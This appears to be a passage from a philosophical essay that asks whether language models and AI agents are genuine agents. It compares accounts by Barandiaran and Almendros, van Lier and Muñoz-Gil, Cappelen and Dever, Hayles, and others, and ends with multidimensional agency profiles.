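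At first sight, language models are even better candidates for the Gregorian floor, since they learn almost everything from what people have written. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that the training text of GPT-3 (2020) came to about 200 billion words, or two million books. At 500 books per lifetime, a person would need 4,000 lifetimes to read that many. An AI agent also uses tools that people invented and can look up how others have solved a problem.

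But Dennett's Gregorian creatures also belong to all the lower floors of the Tower. A child whose grandmother warns her about red berries already knows what it is like to eat something and feel ill. A language model can repeat the warning, and explain it quite well, without having eaten anything. It has much of the top floor without a working Skinnerian floor, which the neurons in the dish do have. Once the model's weights are frozen, rewarding it for a good answer doesn't strengthen whatever produced the answer. An agent built on it has to write the lesson down instead, as a person who could never form a new habit might.

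Whether the model *uses* its inherited culture depends on whether it is an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". On their view, people use the culture stored in the library through the model.

### The case against agency

In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compared definitions of agency from fields as different as robotics and psychology. They found that most described "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". They turned this into three conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

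*Individuality* means the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings. *Normativity* means things can go well or badly for the system by standards that come from how it keeps itself in existence. *Interactional asymmetry* means the system is the source of what it does. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient isn't the source of the movement, even though they may benefit from it.

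A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own parts and membrane, needs sugar to keep doing so, and changes its movements to get the sugar.

The conditions don't require a metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros explain that habits can also form an individual. A woman who thinks of herself as a runner goes running, which strengthens the habit and keeps her a runner. If she stops for long enough, that part of her identity fades. Missing a run can therefore be bad by a standard her own activity created, even if it doesn't harm her health.

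They then apply the conditions to language models. On individuality, they find it hard even to identify the system, which could be the text, the weights or the computer. None of these maintains itself through what the model writes. On normativity, they argue that the standards come from outside, through the measures of error that developers use in training, and that nothing happens to the model if it fails. As further evidence, they say that a model can find mistakes in its earlier answers only when someone asks it to. This evidence is weaker now that models that write out their reasoning often correct themselves without being asked. Their main point still holds, since a model that never corrected itself would survive just as well.

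Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about interactional asymmetry. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and they compare its response to something rolling downhill. But each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, so it partly reshapes the hill as it goes. Tools and notes give it more influence over its later input. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such additions bring a model closer to meeting the condition, but they still don't consider it an agent, because it has no individuality or norms of its own. They call it an automaton for conversation, which can carry out tasks but does not act.

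Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from an AI company, also observes that most present agents need something external, such as a request or a schedule, to start them. They can then call tools, revise their plans and continue until the task is finished, but they don't usually decide whether anything needs doing. Ferreira gives the example of an assistant that receives an urgent warning from work, messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. A good assistant would have to judge which of these justified an interruption. Unlike Barandiaran and Almendros, Ferreira counts a system that acts only when told as an agent if it meets certain minimum conditions, and treats agency above that minimum as a matter of degree.

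Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that present AI systems have genuine agency. They argue that these systems work within the rigid limits of objectives that people have programmed. That describes a chess program better than an AI agent that receives new goals in ordinary language and divides them into smaller goals by itself, although the agent's main goals still come from someone else.

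The example of the runner doesn't rule out machines. An agent could keep notes on how it works, follow them, and revise them after each job until they formed something like a set of habits. Unlike habits, the notes wouldn't fade if they went unused. An engineer could make unused notes disappear, as others have built simulated needs into learning programs, but it would be unclear whether a weakness that someone had deliberately added, and could remove, gave the agent norms of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably say no, but their theory doesn't make the answer obvious.

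### A threshold that doesn't require life

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think a definition of agency should not restrict it in advance to living or conscious things. They start from the idea that some things are "up to" an agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair.

In their model, what an agent can do depends on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, its ways of acting, and its surroundings. Its actions in turn change these factors. An agent must also be able to develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying the stone on everything it finds.

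They exclude single-celled organisms because they think such an organism's reactions depend on its species and not on its own past. *Stentor* is a counterexample, since two genetically identical cells will respond differently to a tap if one has already been tapped sixty times. Such a cell might still fail to qualify because it doesn't form new goals, but they would have to make that argument instead.

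They conclude that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents. People had prepared them for particular kinds of task, so each copy was an example of a type, not an individual with its own history. A group led by Joon Sung Park had gone further in 2023 with Smallville, a simulated town. A language model ran each character, and a paragraph described who the character was. John Lin, for instance, was a pharmacist who loved his family, and his son Eddy was a musician. The characters stored memories of what happened to them and used these to plan.

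Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that the characters could count as genuine agents within the town. Park's group didn't claim this and compared the characters to animated Disney characters. The group also reported that the characters sometimes recalled the wrong event or invented details.

Something can be an agent in one place and not in another, because many abilities depend on surroundings. A fish that can't move on land can still swim. But it is difficult to build something that would work as well outside the town. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest combining the kind of memory used in Smallville with the tools of Coscientist, a system that used a language model to search the web and run chemical reactions with laboratory equipment. They regard Coscientist alone as more like a tool. The agent in the table already combines tools with stored notes, so it is close to what they had in mind. It would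 cross their threshold if its own experience led it to adopt new goals, rather than just new steps towards the goal a user had given it.

### The case for a complete mind

Contrary to Barandiaran and Almendros, Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then argue that mental abilities come as a network. Answering a question requires a belief about the answer and an intention to give it, and intentions involve goals. If ChatGPT really answers questions, it must have the rest of the network too.

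They don't rely on functionalism, and much of their book defends the starting point. They accuse sceptics of two common fallacies. One is to argue that because a model predicts the next word, that is all it does. A banknote is dyed cloth, but it is also worth money. The other is to treat mistakes as evidence that there is no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

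They also reply to arguments that ChatGPT lacks something a mind needs, such as a body or the ability to feel pleasure. One such argument is that desires require pleasure and ChatGPT feels none, so it has no desires. Someone who thinks ChatGPT has desires can reject either premise, or can accept that desires require pleasure and conclude that, if ChatGPT has desires, it must feel pleasure.

The argument is equally valid in both directions, so the conclusion depends on which claim we are more sure of. Cappelen and Dever are surest of what they observe ChatGPT doing. A sceptic will reply that "it understood the question" is already an interpretation, like the remark that a chess computer wants to protect its queen. Cappelen and Dever argue that such remarks about ChatGPT are neither loose talk nor pretence. But even if they are right about what people mean, people can sincerely mean something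 false, as they did for centuries when they said that the sun moved round the Earth.

Hayles, in *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, attributes some cognition to language models, but not the complete mind that Cappelen and Dever attribute to them. Her criteria for cognition in living organisms are sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. Plants meet these criteria, but a thermostat does not, because its response is automatic. She reached her conclusion about language models after asking ChatGPT to interpret a famously ambiguous story by Henry James. The exercise is much better evidence of interpretation than of learning, because interpreting the story would not have changed ChatGPT's weights.

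### Profiles instead of a verdict

Some researchers think we should stop asking whether a system is an agent and instead describe each of its abilities separately. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. A system's levels on these dimensions make up its agency profile, much like the profiles Birch and colleagues proposed for animal consciousness.

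The two language models in the table have the same weights but different profiles. The model in a chat can affect the world only through what its reader does, while the agent can send an email or delete a file itself. The agent would also score higher on long-term planning. Whether either acts for reasons is disputed in much the same way as before. Cappelen and Dever would give both a high score, but Barandiaran and Almendros would probably deny that either model acts at all.

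Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a similar method to help people decide how to regulate AI agents. Their dimensions are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and they don't require an agent to have mental states like a person's. They profile four systems, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving cars. A single score would hide what matters most about these two, which is that AlphaGo can beat a champion but can't do anything except play Go, and that a Waymo car can run someone over. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, also recommends treating agency as having several dimensions, because this allows for many kinds of agent with different abilities.

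Profiles avoid a forced choice between "agent" and "not an agent", but someone still has to choose the dimensions. Neither Dung's list nor Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's includes self-production. On both lists, a bacterium would score lower than a language model that can book a holiday. If we added self-production and having norms of one's own, the bacterium would be ahead on those two dimensions, but the profiles would give us no way to weigh them against the dimensions where the language model is ahead.
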